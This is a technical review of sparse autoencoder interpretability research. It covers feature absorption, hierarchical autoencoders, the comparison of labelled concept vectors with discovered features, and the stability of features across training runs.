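Training doesn't favour the recommended dictionary, even where it is cleaner. Suppose every animal's activation contains a direction $a$ of length one, and a dog's activation is $a + d$, where $d$ also has length one and is perpendicular to $a$. A dictionary with the features $a$ and $d$ reconstructs this activation exactly, with each feature at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with the features $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it exactly, but uses only the second feature, at strength 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the animal feature does not fire on dogs.

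The encoder can easily do this, for example by computing the animal feature's strength as $\mathrm{ReLU}((a-d)^\top h)$, which is 1 for a cat or a horse, whose activations contain other directions instead of $d$, and 0 for a dog. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the dog feature has absorbed the animal feature's role on dogs. Someone who read the passages on which the animal feature fires most strongly would see cats and horses, label the feature "animal", and probably not notice that dogs were missing.

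The right angle doesn't prevent absorption. The two short sides of a right-angled triangle are together longer than the long side, so one feature for the whole of "dog" incurs a smaller penalty than two features for its parts. The features $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0.71, so the penalty favours the kind of collinear pair that Park and colleagues warned about. Top-K autoencoders keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input, so they need no penalty on total weight, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the $k$ places.

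The standard test for absorption in language models, from Chanin and colleagues, uses spelling, where the labels are indisputable. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so a feature for "s" should fire on all of them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 36 public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. A token counts as absorbed if its first letter can be recovered from the model's activation with a probe, none of the main features for that letter fires, and another feature supplies a large part of the probe's direction. In Top-K dictionaries of about 65,000 features, 22–32% of tokens were absorbed when 20 to 40 features could fire at once. When 160 or more could fire, no Top-K dictionary exceeded 2.4%.

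Relaxing the sparsity has a drawback, though. The table describes the main feature for each letter in three of the large dictionaries, with values averaged over the alphabet. A feature counts as narrower if at least half of its tokens are under that letter.

| Features active per token | How often the main feature fires when a narrower one does | Share of the letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature fires | Share of the main feature's tokens that start with the letter |
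|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 35% | 80% |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 42% |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 16% |

With 640 active features, absorption disappears, but the main feature for a letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. It is a reliable parent mainly because it fires on so many tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption, hierarchy and features with many meanings are the same relation at different sparsities, and that researchers should report a dictionary's sparsity with any claim about its structure.

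Real absorption is also messier than the dog example, because the features that take over from a parent are often not its children. In one smaller dictionary, the main feature for "s" missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" that also fires on "estanding". Across the dictionaries, almost none of the absorbing features lay inside the region of the feature they replaced, and about half of the tokens that activated them started with other letters.

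### What a good hierarchy should do

Several groups have designed autoencoders to encourage hierarchies, but each tested its design differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of requirements. People should be able to understand each feature. A child should be more specific than its parent, and siblings should have something in common. A parent should fire whenever its child does, usually at least as strongly, and when a parent fires, a child should often fire too. The strengths of parent and child should also rise together.

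They measure all this without labels. A feature counts as more specific if the images that activate it are more alike. For the firing requirements, the two most important scores are

$$s_{\text{ai}} = P(\text{parent fires} \mid \text{child fires}), \qquad s_{\text{cc}} = \rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)$$

where $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the strengths of the parent and its children, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over inputs on which at least one child fires. A low first score indicates the absorption described above, which Grandien and colleagues call hard. The second score is meant to detect a soft form, in which the parent still fires but weakens as the child gets stronger.

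For example, suppose the dog feature points along $a/2 + d$, and dogs have activations $a + sd$ for different values of $s$. The dog feature supplies $s(a/2 + d)$, so the animal feature supplies the remaining $(1 - s/2)a$. Its strength is 0.75 when $s$ is 0.5, and 0.5 when $s$ is 1. The animal feature is active in both cases, but anyone who read its strength as the model's confidence that the text is about an animal would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

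### Six autoencoders on images

Grandien and colleagues compared six kinds of autoencoder, each with about 6,100 features, of which 64 could fire at once. They trained the autoencoders on web image embeddings from two vision encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the internal representations of image patches in Gemma-4 E2B, a model that takes both images and text. For five of the autoencoders, they built the hierarchy after training by making one feature the parent of another if it fired during at least 90% of the child's activity. The sixth, the hierarchical autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues, has a built-in hierarchy. The table gives the results for CLIP.

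| Autoencoder | How it works | Variance explained | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K | Keeps the 64 strongest features | 89% | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG | Penalises separate groups of features by different amounts | 86% | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Small dictionaries inside the large one must each rebuild the input | 89% | 1,012 | 2 |
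| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Must rebuild the input with few and with many active features | 89% | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | Picks features one by one to fit what is left | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | Small dictionaries under each top-level feature | 89% | 6,137 (by design) | 0 |

The standard autoencoder did better than one might expect. A third of its features formed a hierarchy, in which children were mostly more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. But children rarely fired with their parents, and their activation strengths were inconsistent. The version with nested sparsity had the deepest hierarchy and the most consistent firing, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. It placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed angels under birds, presumably because of the wings, and put swimming pools, fishing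 ponds and billiards tables under "pool". CLIP learns from captions, so a shared word can group unrelated pictures.

Matching pursuit rebuilt the images best and produced no hierarchy. This makes sense in the dog example, because once the method has picked a feature for the whole of "dog", nothing remains for an animal feature to explain.

Soft absorption appeared in every autoencoder. The correlation between parents and children was positive on average in each one, but negative in many individual families. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent strengths might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

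### How far to trust the scores

The 90% rule makes the first score nearly uninformative for the five hierarchies built afterwards. If a parent misses many of its child's images, the pair never enters the hierarchy, so hard absorption leads to missing pairs rather than low scores. The size of the hierarchy is a better guide, but near-copies can inflate it. In the version with nested sparsity, about 1,700 features, equivalent to about half of the hierarchy, overlapped heavily with their closest sibling. Some of the hierarchy's depth may therefore come from repeats of the same concept.

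The requirement that a parent fire at least as strongly as its child is also questionable, because the geometry of labelled concepts can violate it without any absorption. In the earlier example, the animal vector has length 1.73, and mammal minus animal has length 2.45. Two unit-length features along these directions would reconstruct the mammal vector exactly, but the child would fire more strongly than the parent. Grandien and colleagues mention the more ordinary exception that a model may have higher confidence that a picture shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's.

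The correlation score avoids this problem but may have another. Grandien and colleagues normalised the CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings before training. If that gave every image a vector of the same length, a stronger child feature would leave less of that length for the parent, even if the autoencoder had absorbed nothing. Running the same test on artificial data with a known hierarchy and no absorption would measure this effect.

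They checked their structural scores on the labelled hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of images whose categories come from WordNet. Children were more specific than their parents in 94% of cases, but an arbitrary hierarchy would probably do well too. A parent's images are those of its children combined, and a combined set is less uniform than its component sets are on average. Even a made-up parent of goldfish and chainsaws would pass. The similarity of siblings, which averaged 0.86 for ImageNet, is the better test, as it was for the vectors of mammal and bird.

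Grandien and colleagues tested whether discovered features form a coherent hierarchy. They didn't compare the discovered hierarchies with ImageNet's, so their results don't show whether features reproduce the hierarchy that people label. The trends were similar across the three encoders, but all of the inputs were images, including Gemma-4's, so whether the trends hold for language is untested.

### An autoencoder with the hierarchy built in

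In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) act on the recommendation of Park and colleagues, with whom they share two authors. Their autoencoder has a top-level dictionary for general concepts and a small dictionary under each of its features. It rebuilds an activation $h$ as

$$\hat h = \sum_{j \in K} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j h) \big)$$

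where $K$ contains the 32 most active top-level features, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and direction of each. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, the small autoencoder picks one child there, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the full space. A "corgi" activation would then be the dog vector plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A child can't fire unless its parent does, so the parent can't fall silent on its own children.

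This also takes little computation. The dictionary has about 16,000 top-level features with 16 children each, or over 260,000 children in total. Comparing an activation with every top-level feature takes nearly 40 million multiplications in Gemma-2-2B, and the steps for the 32 active families add less than 2%.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It rebuilt activations much better than standard autoencoders with the same number of top-level features. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the compute. However, the hierarchical autoencoder can use 32 parents and 32 children to describe each activation, while the standard one uses 32 features. Some of the improvement must come from the extra active features, so a standard autoencoder with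 64 active features would be a fairer comparison.

The new design also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. In another test, Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. Averaged over the six language pairs, two versions of a passage shared about 4.1 of the eight features in the hierarchical autoencoder and 3.4 in the standard one. This improvement is modest, which is also how they describe the gain in interpretability.

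The evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful consists mostly of examples. A feature for marriage has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. One for airports has children for American airports, the size of airports and the word "airport". One for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford. These groupings are easy to understand, but few would appear in WordNet's tree, since divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area. They are topics with subtopics, which may be more useful than a taxonomy to somebody reading a model's activations.

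### Does its success confirm the geometry?

This evidence mostly confirms that the autoencoder's design is useful, but the design leaves out some of the geometry and conflicts with one part of it. Each family of 16 children occupies only four dimensions, and each family of 64 only eight, whereas Park and colleagues' result on natural categories would require 15 and 63. The autoencoder works well even though the children can't form a simplex in so few dimensions. They can still be corners of a polytope.

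The design doesn't force a parent to be at right angles to its children either. The training objective includes an orthogonality penalty, but only between different top-level features. Muchane and colleagues don't report the angles between parents and children after training, and near-right angles would be hard to interpret. A second term in the objective trains the top level to reconstruct activations without the children, which pushes each parent towards the average of what it covers. As with nested word lists, that alone could produce near-right angles.

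The missing constraint might explain why soft absorption persists. Grandien and colleagues found that parents and children fire together, as the design requires, but that their strengths are poorly correlated. Without the constraint, a child's direction can include part of its parent's, as $a/2 + d$ does in the dog example, and the parent can then fire more weakly. A penalty on the overlap between each parent and its own children would discourage this. It would also test the theory better, because one could compare it with a penalty that favours some other angle.

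Muchane and colleagues applied the causal inner product, by whitening the vectors, only in a side experiment on Gemma's unembedding vectors. In the main experiments, they scaled the activations to length one and measured reconstruction error with ordinary Euclidean distance. Whitening seemed to make a large difference in the side experiment. The features for "Queen" included royalty and women with whitening but had no coherent meaning without it. However, they judged this by eye from a selection of words. Whitening also stops a few directions from dominating the reconstruction error, so the improvement doesn't show that angles after whitening have the meaning they have in the theory.

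The same design did badly on images. Grandien and colleagues found that child features were usually less specific than their parents and often had no recognisable meaning. One parent covered kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. This may not be a fair test, because their version had only 361 top-level features, and 32 of them fired on any given image. The average parent was active on 9% of images, compared with about 0.2% of tokens in the large language version. Parents that broad may not divide into coherent children. Still, the result shows that building a hierarchy into the architecture doesn't guarantee that the features' meanings will form one.

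### What "reproduce" can mean

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. They also consider several features together, which count as firing only when all of them do. They then distinguish three ways in which such a group, or a single feature, can match a labelled concept:

- It detects the concept if it fires on every example. It may also fire on other things, so a feature for living things detects "animal".
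- It separates the concept if it also stays silent on everything else in the data.
- It approximates the concept if the two sets nearly coincide across the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the data contain no examples.

In these terms, hard absorption is a failure of detection. A feature that fires on both animals and plants detects "animal" but doesn't separate it from "plant". The vectors that Park and colleagues fitted to word lists can have the same problem, because a concept's members may score high on average while hundreds of other tokens also score high.

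Whether features can separate a concept from other examples depends on where the examples lie. For autoencoders with ReLU features, Zhang and colleagues prove that some group of features can separate a concept exactly when no other example lies in, or arbitrarily close to, the convex hull of the concept's members. Suppose "robin" lies halfway between "dog" and "trout". Then no number of features can separate the concept "mammal or fish" from birds, because any group that fires on "dog" and "trout" also fires on "robin". If the three were corners of a triangle, a single feature would be enough. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find suitable features, even when they exist.

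Groups of features can match a concept much better than single features. On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues tried to pick out a cluster surrounded by others, and scored the result by F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. One ReLU feature reached 0.41, and seven together reached 0.89. A dictionary can therefore contain a labelled concept even if no single feature matches it.

Approximation is the hardest of the three to test because it concerns inputs that nobody has collected. When tench, a type of fish, were left out of the training images, combinations of features learned from other categories still partly detected them.

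In their experiment on Gemma-2-2B, single features fell far short of reproducing a labelled hierarchy. For each letter and each longer prefix, they took the narrowest feature that fires on at least 70% of its tokens. This feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. More often it fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, because it also fired on tokens with the letter in second position or at the start of a later word, such as "getBean" for "b".

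The features reproduced the nesting of the labels even less well. Of 58,104 pairs in which one labelled set contains the other, only 0.8% had a smaller feature inside a larger one. In 39% the two labels shared a single feature, as "w" and "wa" did, and in 29% neither feature contained the other. The prefix "tw" was under "w" instead of "t". Spelling may be an unusually hard case, since grouping words alphabetically is of little use to a language model. But a smaller test on meanings had a similar result. The days of the week had their own features, most of which lay outside the feature for time.

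Zhang and colleagues also started from the features and asked whether their nesting matches anything people would recognise. When the larger feature fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the nested pairs were a kind and a more general kind, such as CNN under news media, compared with only 3% when it fired on over 10% of tokens. But 87% of the nested features had one of these very broad features as their closest parent.

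## What does each starting point impose or leave out?

Researchers who start from labelled concepts know what each vector should mean before they measure anything. Their measurements can therefore disprove their predictions about "animal" and "mammal", and shuffling the words is an obvious control. But they can't find a concept nobody listed, their list may divide concepts differently from the model, and a fitted direction may pick up information the model never uses. Discovered features can include concepts nobody thought of, but the autoencoder's design and training affect which features it finds.

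Most direct comparisons test which vectors better detect a concept or change it in the model's output. Studying geometry also requires knowing which set of vectors has angles worth measuring, and a vector that detects a concept perfectly can still be a bad choice for that.

### A task with three known concepts

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues showed how OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) completes such sentences. Three attributes matter: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used these attributes to compare labelled vectors with sparse autoencoders.

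Their labelled vector for "the next name is Mary" is a difference between two averages:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{next name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Here $a$ is the activation at one place in the model. The overall average plus one such vector for each attribute approximates any single activation. To change "Mary" to "Alice", one subtracts the vector for "Mary" and adds the vector for "Alice". The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with an activation taken from a sentence about Alice.

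With the autoencoders, the researchers could change two features per edit. Standard autoencoders did markedly worse than the labelled vectors, even when trained on the task's own sentences, and worse still when trained on ordinary web text. Top-K autoencoders were competitive, as were gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. They did best when the researchers could pick the features that brought the activation closest to its target, regardless of what they meant.

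Discovered features can therefore control a model about as well as labelled vectors, at least on this task. But labels had already shaped the experiment. The researchers chose the training sentences for the competitive autoencoders and let three features be active at once in the Top-K version, to match the three attributes. The labelled vectors also relied on earlier research into which attributes GPT-2 uses. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial and acknowledge that imposing them is a central limitation.

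The experiment is about control and gives little evidence about angles, because the formula for the labelled vectors fixes some of those angles in advance. If the two name orders are equally common, their vectors add up to zero, so they point in opposite directions whatever the model has learned. Likewise, vectors of equal length for $n$ equally common names have an average pairwise cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. Neural collapse produces the same value, but here it results from subtracting the average vector alone.

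With unlimited data, the formula's vectors for an attribute shrink to zero if no linear probe could detect that attribute. This is a useful safeguard against measuring a direction for a label that has no linear trace in the activations. A probe fitted to a small sample would still return a direction for such a label.

### Five hundred concepts in Gemma-2

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on many more concepts in *AXBENCH*. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took concepts, 500 at a time, from descriptions that language models had written for the features of public autoencoders. For each description, GPT-4o mini wrote passages containing the concept, and ordinary answers from the Gemma models served as counterexamples. Each method that needed training got 144 passages per concept. The test used about 72 others, including decoys that used a related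 word in a different sense.

The detection score in the table is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers added a vector to the activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the answer from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, relevance and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades.

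| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The labelled vectors are clearly better at detecting concepts when features have to be chosen by their descriptions. But choosing the feature that best separates the training passages closes 90% of the gap, so most of the problem seems to lie in the descriptions rather than the features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to apply autoencoders trained on the base model to its instruction-tuned version,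 which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

Choosing features with labelled passages didn't help with steering. This isn't very surprising, because a feature that fires on the word "wedding" doesn't necessarily make the model write about weddings. A fairer test would choose features by their effect on the output.

The detection test is fairly easy. A classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.914, so a good score doesn't show that a vector captures much beyond vocabulary. A harder version of the test, in which only about 1% of passages contain the concept, is more informative. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score was 0.71 for the difference in means, 0.53 for word counts and 0.28 for the features chosen by description, so the labelled vectors do seem to contain more than word counts.

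Labels are cheap once there is a list of concepts. The labelled method's training passages cost about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. The old objection that people can only label a handful of concepts is therefore much weaker. The objection that somebody has to think of the concepts first still stands, because the labelled method took its list from an autoencoder.

Wu and colleagues then trained vectors for about 16,000 concepts. On a two-dimensional map, these vectors formed separate regions for code, mathematics and ordinary text, similar to the lobes that Li and colleagues found among discovered features. However, the training data alone could produce some of this separation. The positive passages for a code concept all answer coding instructions, while 85% of the counterexamples come from other genres. The difference in means for any code concept therefore includes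 the general difference between code and other text, and vectors trained in other ways on the same passages may include it too. Drawing the counterexamples from the same genre as the concept would remove this general difference.

### Equally good detectors can point in different directions

The difference in means and the linear probe have nearly the same detection score, but the difference in means is more than twice as good at steering. Both vectors have length one, and the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention in the same way. So the two vectors for a concept must often point in different directions, even though both come from the same labels and passages.

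Choosing between differences in means and linear classifiers can greatly change the angle between two concepts. Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. One concept adds 1 to the first coordinate, and another adds 1 to the second. The differences in means are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The best linear classifiers point along (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), which are 174 degrees apart, because subtracting most of one coordinate from the other cancels much of the background variation. If we whiten the background variation first, both methods give an angle of 154 degrees.

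Each of these vectors is a reasonable way to represent the concept's location, and the classifiers are the best possible detectors. But we can't determine from detection scores whether the angle between the two concepts is 90, 154 or 174 degrees. To choose, we need a reason to prefer one way of measuring angles, such as the reason Park and colleagues give for the final layer. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the direction (1, −0.9), since that direction serves partly to cancel noise.

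One experiment by Wu and colleagues does concern the whole set of vectors. They trained vectors for the same concepts in both Gemma-2 models, using their own method, which trains one vector for both detection and steering. They then fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from one model's vectors to the other's, and tested it on the 500 benchmark concepts, which they had left out of the fit. Vectors mapped from the smaller model to the larger one detected concepts at least as well as vectors trained in the larger model (0.974 against 0.966), but steered somewhat less well (0.541 against 0.630). The map from the larger model to the smaller one gave similar results.

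Labelled vectors in two models share a good deal of linear structure. This is good evidence that the set as a whole reflects something about the concepts, not only the quirks of one model. But an affine map can change every angle, so its success in mapping one model's vectors to the other's doesn't show that the angles agree.

### The shapes an autoencoder can find

Starting from discovered features avoids the need for a list of labelled concepts but adds assumptions about shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the region where each kind of feature fires.

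| Autoencoder | Where a feature fires | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from everything else |
| Top-K | Where its score is among the $k$ highest | Those separated by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point, or prototype | Those separated by distance |

A flat boundary can fail to separate one concept from others. Suppose one concept lies at (1, 0) and three others lie at (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The first point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, so any straight line leaves at least one of those three on the same side as the first. A single ReLU feature therefore cannot fire on this concept alone.

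Hindupur and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features matched an outlying cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1). Their scores for a cluster closer to the origin never exceeded 0.5, the score of a feature that fires on the whole cluster and on two others of the same size. SpaDE, their own design, scored 1 on both clusters.

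But the limit of 0.5 applies to single features. In the example above, one feature could fire wherever the first coordinate is above 0 and another wherever it is below 2. Both would then fire together only on the concept at (1, 0). This agrees with the theorem by Zhang and colleagues about groups of features.

A Top-K autoencoder activates a fixed number of features, $k$, so it has trouble with concepts that differ in their number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of variation. A Top-K autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more features for the larger clusters. A researcher who counted the Top-K features active on each concept would conclude that all five concepts were equally complex.

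SpaDE gives each prototype $p_i$ a score that falls with its squared distance from the activation $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - p_i \rVert^2\big)$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into nonnegative weights that add up to one, most of them zero. The network then rebuilds the activation as a weighted average of dictionary vectors. On images from ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE had the most accurate features for every class, and some matched their class perfectly, including those for tench and French horn.

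However, these results come from a favourable setting. Hindupur and colleagues point out that the concepts were mutually exclusive. Concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" overlap, and the experiments don't show how SpaDE would handle such a hierarchy. Hindupur and colleagues cite the hierarchical concepts of Park and colleagues as evidence that some concepts have no flat boundary. That seems mistaken, at least for token vectors. In Park and colleagues' theory, every animal word has the same positive score and every other word has a score of zero, so a flat boundary separates them.

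The choice of design can affect whether angles are worth measuring. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish concepts as directions, whose non-negative combinations form a cone, from concepts as points, whose weighted averages fill a polytope. The angle between two points depends on where the origin is. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart seen from (0, 0) but 37 degrees apart seen from (−1, −1), while the distance between them stays the same. Someone who used SpaDE, which treats concepts as points, would therefore do better to study distances. A claim about right angles would make little sense without a reason for the choice of origin.

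### Would another run find the same features?

Even with a fixed design, two training runs can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

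Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

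More runs didn't solve the problem. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a quite different description. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds, which weakens the claim that discovery covers whatever the model represents.

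How much autoencoders disagree between runs depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than Top-K ones. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work on smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2, in which over 90% of features matched between runs. They also learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between its dictionaries may therefore overstate how stable the features are.

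Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 96 Top-K autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and half as many features.

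The unstable features also matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their rarer firing, still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. Someone who wants to study the geometry of meanings could therefore drop the unstable features and lose relatively little, but would have to train several autoencoders first.

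The unstable features may still be useful as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span much the same subspace in every run, so the runs seem to differ mainly in the axes they use for it. Some overlap is expected by chance, because the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. But different axes for the same subspace would make sense for concepts that occupy several dimensions. Suppose one run covers a circle with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual rule none of the features reappears, even though both sets span the same plane and have the same angles between features.

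Feature stability is therefore different from stable geometry. Two runs can share no features and still have the same angles, as on this circle. They can also have different angles when all their features match, because a match at a cosine of 0.7 allows a difference of 46 degrees. If one of two perpendicular features moved that far towards or away from the other, the angle between them would become 44 or 136 degrees. Most matched features are probably much closer than this. A test of stable geometry would measure the same geometric property in every run, such as the angle between two features that appear in all of them, or how fast the variance falls along the axes of the whole cloud. Neither seed study reports this for the angles and cloud shapes that Li and colleagues measured.

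The features also vary with the size of the dictionary, which is why Leask and colleagues (cited by Gerasimov and colleagues) argue that they aren't canonical units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. That seems right, and it applies equally to a list from WordNet, although WordNet's list stays the same when someone repeats the experiment.

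### One cone or two?

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) put both approaches into one framework and use labelled concepts to assess discovered ones. The labelled concepts come from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that score a picture on each concept, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then choose a class using only those scores.

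Both a bottleneck model and an autoencoder have a list of directions and give each input a non-negative score for each direction. All the non-negative combinations of the directions form a cone:

$$C_D = \Big\{ \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

On this view, supervision and sparsity are two ways of choosing a cone in the same space. Rocchi and colleagues expect the two cones to differ, because an autoencoder should find many things that nobody labelled. But they think a good autoencoder's cone should contain, or nearly contain, the labelled directions, and that a few discovered features should be enough to build each one.

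Their main measure of this is coverage. For each labelled direction, they look for the nearest combination of discovered features, penalizing large coefficients. Coverage is the squared length of these combinations divided by the squared length of the labelled directions. They also measure how similar the directions are and how well the discovered features' activity predicts the labelled scores.

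Rocchi and colleagues first compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, and coverage wrongly ranked the untrained ones higher. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the trained autoencoder covered 1% of the labelled directions and the untrained one 87%. The other measures ranked them correctly. For example, the trained features explained 77% of the variance in the labelled scores and the untrained ones 27%. The researchers explain that random directions can inflate coverage, and advise against using any of their measures alone.

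Geometry makes this failure likely. The dictionaries in these experiments have twice as many directions as there are dimensions. At that ratio, the cone of a dictionary of random directions has a 50% chance of filling the whole space. With three times as many directions as dimensions, the chance is close to 100% in high dimensions. A cone that fills the space contains every possible concept, so only the penalty on large coefficients stops coverage from reaching 100%.

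Coverage could also be low even when no feature is missing, because the directions being compared are different types of vector. A bottleneck model's directions are probe weights, which Yao and colleagues showed differ in type from an autoencoder's dictionary directions. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains both concepts exactly. But the best probe for the first concept is (1, −0.9), which lies outside the dictionary's cone, and the nearest point in the cone has only 55% of the probe's squared length.

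Comparing scores avoids this problem because it uses only how strongly each feature fires on each image. It tests detection, meaning whether the discovered features together contain the labelled information. They mostly do, but this test can be easy to pass. On bird photographs with ResNet-50, an older image classifier, trained features explained 96% of the variance in the labelled scores, and untrained features explained 85%.

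The cones contain less information about angles. Any list of directions generates a cone, so the fact that both methods select one is not very informative. If two dictionaries both have cones that fill the space, the cones are identical even when all the angles between directions differ from one dictionary to the other. Matching cones therefore can't show that labelled and discovered concepts are arranged in the same way.

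Rocchi and colleagues mainly want to use the labels as a partial guide for choosing an autoencoder's settings. Letting more features fire improved coverage and the prediction of labelled scores but made individual directions less similar to the labelled ones. They recommend moderate sparsity and about twice as many features as dimensions. Comparing features with labels seems a reasonable way to check whether an autoencoder has missed something obvious, though they tested it only on vision models. It can't show whether the remaining features are meaningful, and those are the main reason to use an autoencoder. Choosing settings only by agreement with the labels could favour dictionaries that recover concepts people had already listed.
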